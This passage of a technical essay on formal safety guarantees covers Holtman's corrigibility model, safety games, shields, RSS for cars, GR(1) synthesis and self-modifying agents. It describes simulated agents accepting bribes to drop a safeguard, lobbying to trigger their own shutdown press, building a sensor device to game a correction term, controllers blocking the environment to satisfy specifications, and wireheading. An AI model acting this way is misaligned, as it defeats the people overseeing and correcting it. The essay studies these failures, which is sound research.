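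$$\max_{a\notin \mathrm{dntu}(x)} Q(a)\;>\;\max_{a\in \mathrm{dntu}(x)} Q(a),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the discounted reward that the agent expects after action $a$, measured by its present reward function. A designer can do something about the Cat by changing what the agent wants.

Holtman simulated the Cat's offer with a lobbying power of 0.6. The agent refused bribes of 0, 2 and 4 cars but accepted 6 cars and every larger bribe tested, up to 14. After accepting, it behaved like the uncorrected agent and lobbied to delay the button press.

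The threshold follows from what the agent loses by accepting. Under its original reward function, the agent loses nothing from a button press, whenever it comes, so its only loss is the cars that its successor will give up in order to lobby. If $L$ is the discounted value of those cars, the agent accepts a bribe of $b$ cars when $2b>L$, because a petrol car earns 2 before the press. It refused 4 cars and accepted 6, so $L$ is between 8 and 12.

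This is a disturbing way to value a safeguard, because the agent's calculation ignores the people who may one day need the button. The agent keeps $f_c$ only because losing it would waste a few cars on lobbying, and it gives up $f_c$ as soon as somebody compensates it for those cars.

The Cat can also change what the agent does before the offer arrives, because the agent foresees the offer. With the bribe fixed at 6 cars and a lobbying power of 1.5, the agent spent steps 1 and 2 lobbying for an earlier press. It took the bribe in step 3, and the press followed at once. Holtman explains that an agent which still has $f_c$ may lobby to put its successor in a position where the successor's behaviour scores best by the original standard. Here an early press leaves the successor no time to waste cars on lobbying. But a corrigible agent is not supposed to cause the press, and this one did so while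 its safeguard was still in place.

### A penalty for changing the reward function

To make the agent harder to bribe, Holtman adds a penalty for any step in which the reward function changes:

$$R'(rx,sy)=R(rx,sy)-\begin{cases}10000 & \text{if } s\neq r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The new agent refused a bribe of 5,004 cars and accepted one of 5,006. The bribe and the penalty arrive in the same step, so discounting does not affect the comparison. The agent now accepts when

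$$2b>L+10000,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad b>\tfrac{L}{2}+5000 .$$

At 2 per car, 5,000 cars offset a penalty of 10,000. The threshold therefore moves from between 4 and 6 cars to between 5,004 and 5,006, as in the simulation.

The penalty does not help against the Weasel. An agent that will lose its reward function whatever it does will also incur the 10,000 penalty whatever it does, and a penalty that is the same for every action cannot change which action is best.

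A large penalty also has two drawbacks, which Holtman points out. The first is that the agent devotes a lot of resources to unlikely hazards. If an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of changing the reward function, the penalty alone adds an expected loss of 1, equivalent to half a petrol car. The agent will give up that much production in every step to remove the danger. Holtman gives the example of an agent that builds elaborate defences against giant meteorites.

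The other cost is that the agent becomes easy to threaten. Suppose an attacker demands 2 cars and threatens to change the reward function if the agent doesn't pay. The cars are worth 4. If the attacker carries out the threat with probability $q$, and paying removes the danger, the agent pays when

$$q\,(L+10000)>4 .$$

With the penalty, the agent gives in to a threat to remove $f_c$ even if it thinks the attacker has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of acting. Without the penalty, it would give in only if $qL>4$, which means it would have to think the attacker at least 33 to 50 per cent likely to act, depending on the value of $L$. The penalty that protects the agent from bribes of up to 5,000 cars thus makes it give in to threats that are roughly a thousand times less credible.

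An infinite penalty would not help. No finite bribe could then succeed, but any threat with a non-zero chance of being real would get the agent to hand over everything it had. And if every action carried some tiny risk to the reward function, every action would score minus infinity, leaving the agent no basis for choosing. So the designers need a finite penalty, and to choose it well they again need knowledge about the environment, namely roughly which accidents, bribes and threats the agent will meet.

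C1 handles threats poorly. If the agent hands over cars and the attacker keeps the bargain, the reward function is certain to survive, so C1 holds and the corrigibility proof applies, although the attacker can demand more cars in the next step. An agent can therefore satisfy every condition of the proof while a blackmailer controls the factory. If the agent refuses, its action is no longer *certain* to preserve the reward function, so C1 fails even if the attacker never carries out the threat.

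### A test for "unstoppable"

A process is unstoppable only if nothing the agent could do, or could have done earlier, would stop it. Control theory has an exact version of this idea. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, 1987) studies a supervisor that watches a machine and can forbid some events, such as starting a motor, but not others, such as a breakdown.

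Let $L_G$ be the set of all histories of events that the machine can physically produce, and $K$ the set that the designer is willing to allow. Every beginning of an allowed history must be allowed too. Let $\Sigma_u$ be the set of events that the supervisor cannot forbid. Then $K$ is controllable if

$$K\Sigma_u\cap L_G\subseteq K .$$

A set $K$ of allowed histories is controllable if, whenever an uncontrollable event can happen after an allowed history, the history with that event added is also allowed. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a supervisor can hold the machine to exactly the histories in $K$ if and only if $K$ is controllable and not empty.

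Suppose the designer allows the set $K$ of all histories in which the wiring stays intact. If the Weasel can get in after any history, $K$ is not controllable. If it can get in only through an open door, the designer can shrink $K$ to the histories in which the agent keeps the door shut, and this smaller set is controllable. The designer still has to find out how much of $K$ must be given up.

For a world with finitely many states, this is a safety game. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes such games as a contest between an agent and an adversarial environment that take turns to move. The agent wins if the game never leaves a given set of safe states. The states from which it can be sure of winning form the winning region $W$, and one can find them by elimination. Start with all safe states as $W_0$. In each round, keep only the states in which some action leads back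 into the current set, whatever the environment does:

$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k:\ \text{some action } a \text{ has all its possible successors in } W_k\,\}.$$

Stop when a round eliminates nothing. What is left is $W$.

In a small example, a weasel is fast but bound by ordinary physical limits. The agent controls a door, and the computer's wiring runs through a cable duct off the hall.

| State | What the agent can do, and what may follow | Eliminated |
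|---|---|---|
| Sealed: door shut, weasel outside | Keep it shut → Sealed<br>Open it → Open | Never |
| Open: door open, weasel outside | Shut it → Sealed or Hall<br>Leave it → Open or Hall | Round 3 |
| Hall: weasel in the hall | Set a trap → Caged or Duct<br>Wait → Hall or Duct | Round 2 |
| Duct: weasel in the cable duct | Anything → Chewed | Round 1 |
| Caged: weasel in a cage | Anything → Caged | Never |
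| Chewed: wiring destroyed | Anything → Chewed | At the start (unsafe) |

Chewed is the only unsafe state. Round 1 eliminates Duct, because every action there leads to Chewed. Round 2 eliminates Hall, because the weasel may reach the duct whether or not the agent sets a trap. Round 3 eliminates Open, because the weasel may slip into the hall even while the door is closing. Round 4 eliminates nothing, because the agent can keep the door shut in Sealed, and Caged is safe whatever the agent does. So $W$ consists of Sealed and Caged, and the only action allowed in Sealed is to keep the door shut.

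From Open, one possible weasel defeats every policy the agent could follow, because it always slips in, avoids the trap and finds the wiring. This is true even though nothing bad has happened yet in Open, where the weasel is still outside and shutting the door may well work. "Unstoppable" therefore has an exact meaning relative to a state: a process is unstoppable from $s$ if $s$ lies outside $W$. The same weasel is unstoppable from Open but stoppable from Sealed. In Holtman's version no state offers any protection, so the elimination removes every state.

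The Cat passes this test because the computation ignores rewards. An agent that can always refuse the bribe is inside $W$ and leaves only by choice. The door could tempt an agent in the same way if opening it brought in a valuable delivery. A proof about a reward-maximising agent therefore has to show both that the agent starts inside $W$ and that its best action never leads out of it. C1 covers both points, but it applies to every state, so Duct makes it fail in the door example even for an agent that starts in Sealed and never opens the door. A condition restricted to $W$ would be enough for an agent that starts there and has no incentive to leave.

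The computation also produces the most permissive safe strategy, which allows every action that cannot lead out of $W$. Cano Córdoba cites the classical result that this strategy is unique and needs no memory, and that the computing time grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. The computation is therefore quick for the example of the door and the weasel. In Holtman's model, though, each state contains a complete record of the universe so far, so nobody could list all the states.

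What counts as unstoppable also depends on what the agent can see and remember. If its observations arrive late, it needs an action that is safe in every state the world may have reached in the meantime. In an example from Cano Córdoba, the delay is one step and the agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$. Switching from one to the other may be unsafe, so an agent that remembers its last action can stay safe by repeating it. An agent without that memory has no winning strategy in the same environment. Adding the last $\delta$ actions to each state turns a game with a delay of $\delta$ steps into an ordinary game, but the number of states grows exponentially with the delay.

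### When a safety filter leaves no action

Engineers use the same idea to build shields, filters that remove dangerous actions before an agent chooses among the rest. Most real systems always carry some risk, so a shield for them has to work with probabilities instead of worst cases. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, define one that permits the actions

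$$\Delta(s)=\{\,a:\ \sigma(s,a)\le\lambda\,\}.$$

Here $\sigma(s,a)$ is the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state if the agent takes action $a$ now and then acts as safely as possible for the next $n$ steps. The designer sets the lookahead $n$ and the tolerance $\lambda$.

For an agent that always knows its true state, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n'$ steps is at most

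$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n'} .$$

Over 100 steps, the bound is 9.5 per cent with $\lambda=0.001$ and 63 per cent with $\lambda=0.01$. The bound does not depend on the shield's lookahead $n$. For example, if the only permitted action fails with probability $\lambda$ in every step, the risk equals the bound whatever the value of $n$.

The proof makes two assumptions. "Initially safe" means that the shield permits at least one action in the starting state. "No stuck" means that the shielded agent never reaches a stuck state, which is a state that is not unsafe but in which the shield permits no action.

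The door example shows how an agent can get stuck even though the shield approved each of its steps. Suppose that when the agent shuts an open door, the weasel slips in one time in five, and that the trap misses one time in ten. Leaving the door open is riskier than shutting it, and waiting in the hall is riskier than setting the trap. Set $\lambda=0.01$ and $n=1$. The shield permits opening the door, because the weasel cannot reach the wiring within one step of Open. It also permits shutting the door again, because even from Hall the weasel needs two more steps. But if the weasel gets into the hall, even setting the trap has a risk of 0.1, so the shield permits neither that nor waiting, and the agent is stuck.

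With $n=3$, the shield detects the problem in time. The risk of opening the door is then $0.2\times0.1=0.02$, above the tolerance, so the door stays shut. But no fixed lookahead is enough for every system. For any given lookahead, Scarbro and colleagues construct an example in which a permitted action leads to a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They conclude that the chance of getting stuck has no general bound, and that their theorem has to assume it doesn't happen.

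The elimination method does not need this assumption. It has no fixed horizon and removes states until every remaining state has an action that keeps the agent among the remaining states, so an agent that starts in $W$ cannot get stuck. However, it treats every possible event as if it were going to happen, so if every action carries a small risk of disaster, it eliminates every state. A shield with a tolerance can accept such risks, but then somebody has to check that accepting them repeatedly does not lead the agent into a dead end.

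Earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available in the same state. They always permit at least one action, but they give no overall guarantee, because even the safest action may be almost certain to end in disaster. Scarbro and colleagues prefer to let the shield reject every action and to treat this as a signal to abort or hand over to a human operator. That seems sensible for their test case, an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway, since an aircraft on the ground can usually stop. It would not help in Hall, where the weasel keeps moving while the agent waits.

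The problem gets worse if the agent is unsure what state it is in. The aircraft's neural network estimates its position from images and can be wrong, so Scarbro and colleagues have it output a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield then permits only actions that are acceptable for every position in the set, so a larger set leaves fewer actions. In the experiments, this shield could make the aircraft safer but could also cause it to get stuck. The paper leaves a proof of overall safety for an agent with imperfect perception to future work.

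### A car that cannot avoid every crash

On a public road, the elimination method would leave a car almost no actions to choose from. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. Their example is a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, surrounded on all sides. The car cannot get away, and no action can guarantee that the others won't hit it. It could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot, because they arise on every highway with more than two lanes.

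The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore weakened the property. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), guarantees only that the car will never *cause* an accident. It expresses mathematically the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. The model formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can without causing another. Without the last rule, the car could drive into an avoidable crash as long as someone else had created the danger.

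For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the rule against hitting anyone from behind becomes a minimum distance. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars and $\rho$ the rear car's response time. The worst case is that the front car brakes at up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ while the rear car is still accelerating at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$, and that the rear car then brakes at only $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The safe distance is

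$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+ ,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces a negative result with zero. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance that the front car covers.

Suppose, for illustration, that both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 1 second, an acceleration limit of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car may need $30+1+128=159$ metres to stop and the front car at least 56.25, so the safe distance is 102.75 metres. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s², the safe distance falls to about 60 metres.

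When the gap becomes smaller than $d_{\min}$, the rear car may do anything within the acceleration limit during its response time. It must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and once stopped it may not set off while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front. A crash can only happen after a safe gap becomes unsafe, and at that moment the car still has enough room to complete this response. Each dangerous episode therefore ends without a crash, and the next one starts from a safe gap. Like the elimination method, the formula identifies positions from which the agent can stay safe whatever its surroundings do, but here the surroundings include only reasonable drivers.

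That limit is the proof's assumption about its environment. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 45 metres and the gap in the example is 11.25 metres too short in the worst case. A higher value of $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ covers more drivers but requires longer gaps. If the value is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. The gap in the example is then 159 metres, and normal traffic becomes impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these numbers, so the law would partly determine the environment class of a safety proof. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates the RSS rules into a logic of obligation and permission, likewise treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as one that each society draws for itself.

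The weaker property can hold even when there is a crash. If the front car brakes harder than the assumption allows and the rear car hits it despite a proper response, the promise not to cause accidents still holds because the front driver is blamed for acting unreasonably, but this does not help the passengers. The theorem covers more real situations than a promise of no crashes could, but only because its definition of blame excuses the rear car when the assumption fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do prove that there would be no accidents if every road user kept to the assumptions and responded properly, but today's drivers do not meet that condition.

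Defining blame correctly also takes care. If two cars are driving slowly up a hill and the front one slows down and rolls back into the other, a rule that always blames the rear car would blame the wrong one. The proof for a single lane assumes that no car drives backwards, and later parts of the model add separate rules for cars that move towards each other.

RSS also faces the problem of getting stuck. A car in traffic has to respond to many others at once, and the required responses could conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules under which each nearby car only places an upper limit on acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. They warn that a small change would break this guarantee. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time, leaving it no permitted action.

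Later work has made parts of RSS more rigorous and easier to apply. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticised the original for stating its rules without a formal logic, so that nobody could derive their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) modelled RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with both continuous motion and discrete decisions, and proved that the rules prevent collisions and are optimal, though only for motion along a lane. It also turned the model into Python code while preserving the safety proof, so that researchers can compare simulated cars with the model and trace any failures back to it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites a C++ library for RSS, tests on pre-crash scenarios from the US road-safety agency, and a calibration of the model against recordings of everyday driving.

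## Assumptions that the agent itself can make false

In the examples so far, a weasel, a blackmailer, and a driver who braked too hard broke the assumptions of a proof. An agent can also break an assumption itself, and has a reason to if doing so raises its reward. Holtman discovered such a case while trying to complete the corrigibility proof. The proof needed C3, the constraint that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function is in the agent's memory. Holtman therefore asked whether an agent could make C3 false by its own action and gain from doing so, and found that it could.

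### Virtual self-sabotage

The agent builds a device with a sensor and a switch. The sensor reads the reward function in the agent's computer. If it detects $R_S$, the function that applies after the button press, the switch slows or stops the production of electric cars.

The device never goes off in the real factory, so it doesn't interfere with the electric cars the agent will build after the press. The agent's memory holds the combined function $R$ both before and after the press, and $R$ only acts like $R_S$ once the press has happened. An agent with $R_S$ itself in memory exists only in the calculation of the correction $f_c$, which subtracts that agent's expected reward, $V(R_S, R_S x)$, from $V(R'_N, R'_N x)$. The device lowers this imaginary agent's expected reward, so the real agent receives a larger correction.

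Suppose the factory runs forever with a discount factor of 0.9, and the device would cut the electric line's output from ten cars per step to one. The sums at the moment of the press are as follows.

| | Without the device | With the device |
|---|---|---|
| $V(R'_N, R'_N x)$ | 200 | 200 |
| $V(R_S, R_S x)$ | 100 | 10 |
| Correction $f_c$ | 100 | 190 |
| Reward from the electric cars that the agent really builds | 100 | 100 |
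| Total | 200 | 290 |

A device that stopped the line completely would reduce the subtracted term to zero, but it would also trigger $g_c$, the penalty for letting $V(R_S,R_S x)$ fall below 5. So $g_c$ limits the sabotage but doesn't prevent it.

The extra 90 also gives the agent a reason to hurry. If the press is one step away, the 90 is worth only 81 now, so an immediate press would be worth 9 more. The agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2, for each step it spends lobbying.

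In Holtman's simulation with a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent built petrol cars in steps 1 and 2 and gave up production in step 3 to build the device. It then lobbied for an earlier press in steps 4 and 5, and the press came after step 5 instead of step 6. This agent had both $f_c$ and $g_c$, the design the proof is about, but it still broke the requirement not to cause the press.

The theorem still holds, because C3 covers every possible state of the world. A universe in which someone could build a sensor that reads the agent's memory violates C3 from the start, even if no such sensor exists yet. An engineer who inspected the factory on the first day and found no such sensor would therefore have checked much less than the proof requires.

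### Hiding the memory, or changing the calculation

One remedy is to make the sensor useless. After the press, an agent with $R$ and an agent with $R_S$ behave identically, so a sensor could tell them apart only by measuring the memory or calculations inside the computer. Holtman suggests shielding the computer and placing generators of electromagnetic, acoustic and even gravitational noise outside the shielding. Both would be surrounded by a safety zone like the one for the button. The sensor could then hardly ever distinguish the two functions, and the device would raise the correction by only a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, less than the utility lost by building it.

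A sensor could still recognise the other imaginary agent, which has $R'_N$ in memory, because that agent keeps building petrol cars after the press. But the real agent has no motive to sabotage it, because doing so would lower the term that $f_c$ adds.

Shielding can fail because the sabotage takes place in the agent's predictions. If an agent with a flawed model of physics wrongly predicts that some sensor can detect signals through the shielding, it will expect to gain from building the device, even though the sensor would never work. Every real agent has an imperfect model of physics, so shielding is least reliable for the agents that people could build.

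Holtman's preferred remedy changes the calculation, so that the imaginary agents have the same memory contents as the real one. Let $TS$ be a rule that interprets $R$ as $R_S$ and leaves other functions alone, and let $TN$ interpret $R$ as $R'_N$ in the same way. An agent that follows $TS$ has $R$ in memory but acts on $R_S$. The improved correction is

$$f_{cT}(rx)=V_p^{TN}(R'_N,\,rx)-V_p^{TS}(R_S,\,rx),$$

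where $V_p^{TN}$ and $V_p^{TS}$ are the values achieved by agents that follow these rules. The sensor now finds $R$ in the imaginary factory too, and the device stays off. In the example, the subtracted term remains at 100, and the agent would sacrifice a step of production for nothing.

The proof for the improved agent never exchanges one reward function in memory for another, so it needs neither C2 nor C3. One constraint is enough:

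$$\textbf{(CC1)}\qquad \pi_p^*(Rx),\ \ \pi_p^{*TN}(Rx),\ \ \pi_p^{*TS}(Rx)\ \in\ \mathrm{dntu}(x)\quad\text{for all } x.$$

CC1 applies C1 to the real agent and both new imaginary ones, so the Weasel and the Cat can still break it. The result is also a little harder to interpret, because after the press the theorem compares the agent with one that holds $R$ and treats it as $R_S$, whereas the earlier theorem used an agent that had $R_S$. This drawback seems small compared with the benefit of ruling out a whole type of attack.

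### Specifications that a robot can meet by blocking a door

The same fault occurs in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from logical specifications, although these controllers usually have no reward to maximise. The user writes an assumption $A$ about the environment and a guarantee $G$ about the system, and a program searches for a controller that makes "if $A$, then $G$" true in every run. This implication is true whenever $A$ is false, so a controller can succeed by making $A$ false.

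Many tools use a restricted form of specification called GR(1), from Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*:

$$(\mathsf{GF}\,p_1\wedge\dots\wedge \mathsf{GF}\,p_m)\rightarrow(\mathsf{GF}\,q_1\wedge\dots\wedge \mathsf{GF}\,q_n).$$

$\mathsf{GF}\,p$ means that $p$ is true infinitely often. This form is attractive because the computation it requires grows only with the square of the number of states.

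Suppose a robot has to keep visiting rooms A and B, which are connected by a door that opens into room A. In each step, people first open or shut the door, and the robot can then go through if it is open. From room A, the robot can also push the door shut and lean on it, and then nobody can open it. The specification is

$$\mathsf{GF}\,\text{open}\rightarrow(\mathsf{GF}\,\text{in A}\wedge\mathsf{GF}\,\text{in B}).$$

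If people open the door whenever they can, three possible controllers do the following.

| What the robot does | Door opens again and again | Robot keeps visiting both rooms | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits clear of the door and goes through when it opens | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Leans on the door forever | No | No | Met |
| Stays in a corner of room A | Yes | No | Violated |

The robot that leans on the door meets the specification, even though it is as useless as the robot in the corner and causes more trouble.

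Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that synthesis programs regularly produce controllers of this kind. They gave one such program, slugs, a maze of six cells in which a robot had to keep visiting two of the corners. They assumed that a second robot would keep visiting the other two, and so would always eventually clear the passage. The controller from slugs waited for the second robot to pass, then parked the first robot permanently in one of the corners the second robot needed. If the second robot didn't set off at once, the controller parked the first robot in the passage instead. In both cases, neither robot kept visiting both of its corners.

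The safety rules limit this harm. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) points out that slugs requires a controller to keep its safety rules even if the environment later fails to make the progress that the user assumed. A controller that blocks the second robot is therefore allowed to stop working towards its goals, but not to start colliding with things. This protection covers only the hazards that someone wrote rules for. A robot that leans on a door could still block a fire exit if no rule forbids it.

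### Well-separation

In 2010, Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli called a specification well-separated if the system can never force the environment to violate the specification's assumptions, whatever legal situation they have reached.

Conner and colleagues describe a test for this. It removes all the rules that bind the system and replaces the system's goal with an impossible one. The system can then win only by forcing the environment to violate the assumptions. If it can do so from any state that the environment can legally reach, the specification is not well-separated. Because the test ignores the system's own rules, it flags the door even if another rule forbids the robot to touch it.

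*On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) shows how to find a core, a minimal set of assumptions that together cause the problem. For the door, the core consists of the assumptions that the door opens again and again and that it stays shut while the robot leans on it. Neither causes the problem alone. Maoz and Ringert ran their tools on 79 specifications and concluded that a lack of well-separation is a common problem. Spectra, a synthesis tool from Tel Aviv University, now includes the test for well-separation and the search for a core.

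With the core in hand, the user can often repair the specification. In the door example, it is enough to assume

$$\mathsf{GF}(\text{open}\ \vee\ \text{robot leaning on the door}).$$

People can always keep to this assumption. A robot that leans on the door forever now makes the assumption true but fails to visit room B, so it violates the specification. A robot that stays clear can still rely on the door opening. The change resembles the step from $f_c$ to $f_{cT}$, since in both cases the agent can still physically interfere but no longer gains anything by it.

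Conner and colleagues built the test into software that turns specifications into controllers for real robots, including a quadcopter. They treat a failed test as a warning, and they separately check every finished controller for situations from which it can no longer reach the user's goal. The extra check was needed because one way of writing the assumption about retrying failed actions produced controllers that were formally correct but could loop forever without reaching the goal. The software does not deploy a controller if it confirms such a defect. However, a controller that passes the check may still prevent the environment from satisfying the assumptions.

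### Controllers that leave the environment a way to comply

Majumdar and colleagues changed the synthesis method instead, so that it excludes these controllers even when the specification is badly written. Let $L(f)$ be the set of all runs that can occur under the strategy $f$, let $L_A$ be the set of runs in which the environment makes the progress assumed of it, and let $\mathrm{pfx}$ stand for the set of all finite beginnings. In addition to the usual implication, they require

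$$\mathrm{pfx}(L(f))=\mathrm{pfx}\big(L(f)\cap L_A\big).$$

At every point in every run, the agent's strategy must leave the environment some way to make the assumed progress. Majumdar and colleagues call such a strategy non-conflicting. The robot that leans on the door forever violates this condition, and so does a robot that waits at first but starts leaning for good if the door has stayed shut for ten steps. The door may stay shut for the first ten steps, and after that the second robot's strategy leaves the environment no way to make the assumed progress.

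A user could not get the same effect by adding another guarantee. An ordinary guarantee constrains only what happens in a single run, so it cannot express non-conflictingness, which depends on what else could have happened. The requirement therefore has to be built into the algorithm.

The safe-set computation in the weasel example used a single loop. Ordinary GR(1) synthesis nests three loops, because the controller must make progress as well as stay safe, and the method of Majumdar and colleagues nests four. Their method adds a two-part test on each state. Some move by either side must lead into a target set $P$, and the system must also be able to force the next state into $P$ or a fallback set $P'$. Progress therefore only has to be possible at that step, provided that the system can keep the game within acceptable bounds.

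The extra loop hardly affects how the number of steps grows. For $n$ states and $d$ nested loops, that number is of the order of $n^{\lceil d/2\rceil}$, which is $n^2$ for both three and four loops.

If the environment keeps its assumptions whenever it can, the resulting controller makes both $A$ and $G$ true, which is what the user wanted from the implication. Some specifications have no non-conflicting solution, and the algorithm reports this. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, pursue the same aim with "kind controllers", which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption. They also offer faster ways to detect specifications that are not well-separated.

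### Computing how much to assume

In the work described so far, the user chooses the assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) starts from a specification that no system can meet and computes an assumption that makes it achievable. The assumption should restrict the environment as little as possible, and the system should not be able to make it false.

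The motivating case came from hardware design. A circuit must eventually grant every request, but it must not grant anything in the step after a "cancel" signal or after another grant. If the environment sends "cancel" in every step, the circuit can never grant a request. Assuming that "cancel" never occurs removes this problem, but a circuit built on that assumption could ignore the signal. It is enough to make the much weaker assumption that after each request, there will eventually be a step in which either "cancel" is absent or the circuit has issued a grant.

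There may be no single weakest assumption. Suppose a robot must pick one of two doors and wait there until it opens, without switching. Assuming that the left door will open is enough, and so is assuming that the right one will. A single weakest assumption would have to cover both cases, but assuming only that at least one door will open is not enough, because the robot does not know which one to wait at.

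To avoid this difficulty, Chatterjee and colleagues measure an assumption by how many environment moves it restricts. They represent the specification as a game on a graph and work in two stages.

The first stage finds all states from which the system and the environment could still succeed if they cooperated, and forbids every environment move that leads out of this set. In the weasel example, cooperation can still save the wiring in Sealed, Open, Hall and Caged, but not in Duct, so the algorithm would forbid the weasel to go from the hall into the duct. The safe-set computation excluded Open and Hall because it assumed nothing about the weasel, whereas this stage keeps both states by assuming that the weasel will not make that move. It runs in polynomial time in the size of the graph and produces the unique smallest set of forbidden moves that works from every state in the cooperative set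 without excluding any run that would have been safe anyway.

The next stage adds a fairness assumption for certain environment moves: if the opportunity for such a move keeps coming up, the environment keeps taking it. For the robot with rooms A and B, the assumption would be that if the robot keeps waiting clear of the shut door, people keep opening it. The robot cannot make this false by leaning on the door, because that only removes the opportunity to open it.

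Finding the smallest set of fair moves in a graph is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Chatterjee and colleagues instead find a locally minimal set, meaning a sufficient set from which no single move can be dropped. For goals of the form "again and again" or "always from some point on", this takes time polynomial in the size of the graph. But constructing the graph from a general logical specification can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Like the safe-set computation, the method needs a list of all states, so it does not apply directly to Holtman's universes.

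Later tools suggest assumptions for GR(1) specifications directly. In *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert present two algorithms. The first can find many different repairs but sometimes finds none even when some exist, while the second always finds a repair if one exists but returns only one. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) treats a specification as a set of separate assumptions and guarantees, so that a program can modify them one at a time.

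*Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* (2023) found that unnecessary assumptions are very common in benchmark specifications. Its method removes assumptions until dropping any of the rest would make the task impossible. Controllers built from the reduced sets keep their guarantees in more environments, and removing the extra assumptions saved time overall in almost all cases.

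## Damage to the agent's memory, program and reward signal

A safety proof applies to a policy only while the policy runs as written. The machine running it may have the wrong history in memory, its program may be overwritten, and its reward signal may be incorrect.

Rare accidents do little harm to a proof. Suppose that in each step the chance of damage to the memory or program is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the agent does. Until the first damage, the agent behaves exactly like an undamaged copy, so a guarantee that the copy keeps for $n$ steps still holds with probability at least $1-n\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, that is 99 per cent over 10,000 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss of value is at most

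$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k k\varepsilon=\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}=9\varepsilon .$$

The condition "whatever the agent does" is hard to meet, because an agent that can reach the computer it runs on can raise the chance of damage to 1, and may have a reason to.

### Programs that the agent or the world can rewrite

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published models of such agents in 2011 and 2012. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes them as models in which some of the agent's actions change the program that will choose its later actions and, in one of the 2012 models, the environment can change the agent too. In the most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of embedded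 agents, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Assuming so little is also a problem for safety proofs. If the environment class contains every program that could run on that tape, it contains an Unstoppable Weasel for every agent, so no guarantee about behaviour holds.

Everitt and colleagues make stronger assumptions, which let them prove more. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will use in the next step. (A utility function serves the same purpose as a reward function, but it belongs to the agent and scores the history so far.) The agent can make any such change at any time. In this model, a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock counts as having chosen a new policy.

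The paper's main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives everything the maximum score of 1. Whether the agent submits this command depends on how it evaluates the future after the change. For illustration, suppose that the original function gives 0.6 per step for good play and 0.1 per step for the random moves the changed agent would make, and that the discount factor is 0.9.

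| Agent | Whose moves it predicts after the change | Which function scores them | Value of playing on | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its present policy's | The new one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present policy's | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The changed agent's | The present one | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy scores higher by its standard. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it does not foresee that the change will affect its play, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it would make one good move, worth 0.6, and then random moves worth only 0.9 in total.

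If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts acts just as well by the original utility function. This general theorem is proved by induction. The agent assigns every possible percept (whatever the environment returns) a positive probability, so a successor policy that would act worse after even one percept has a lower expected value today, and the agent does not choose it. The theorem covers only histories that can arise from the agent's choices, so a successor may have terrible plans for situations it will never reach.

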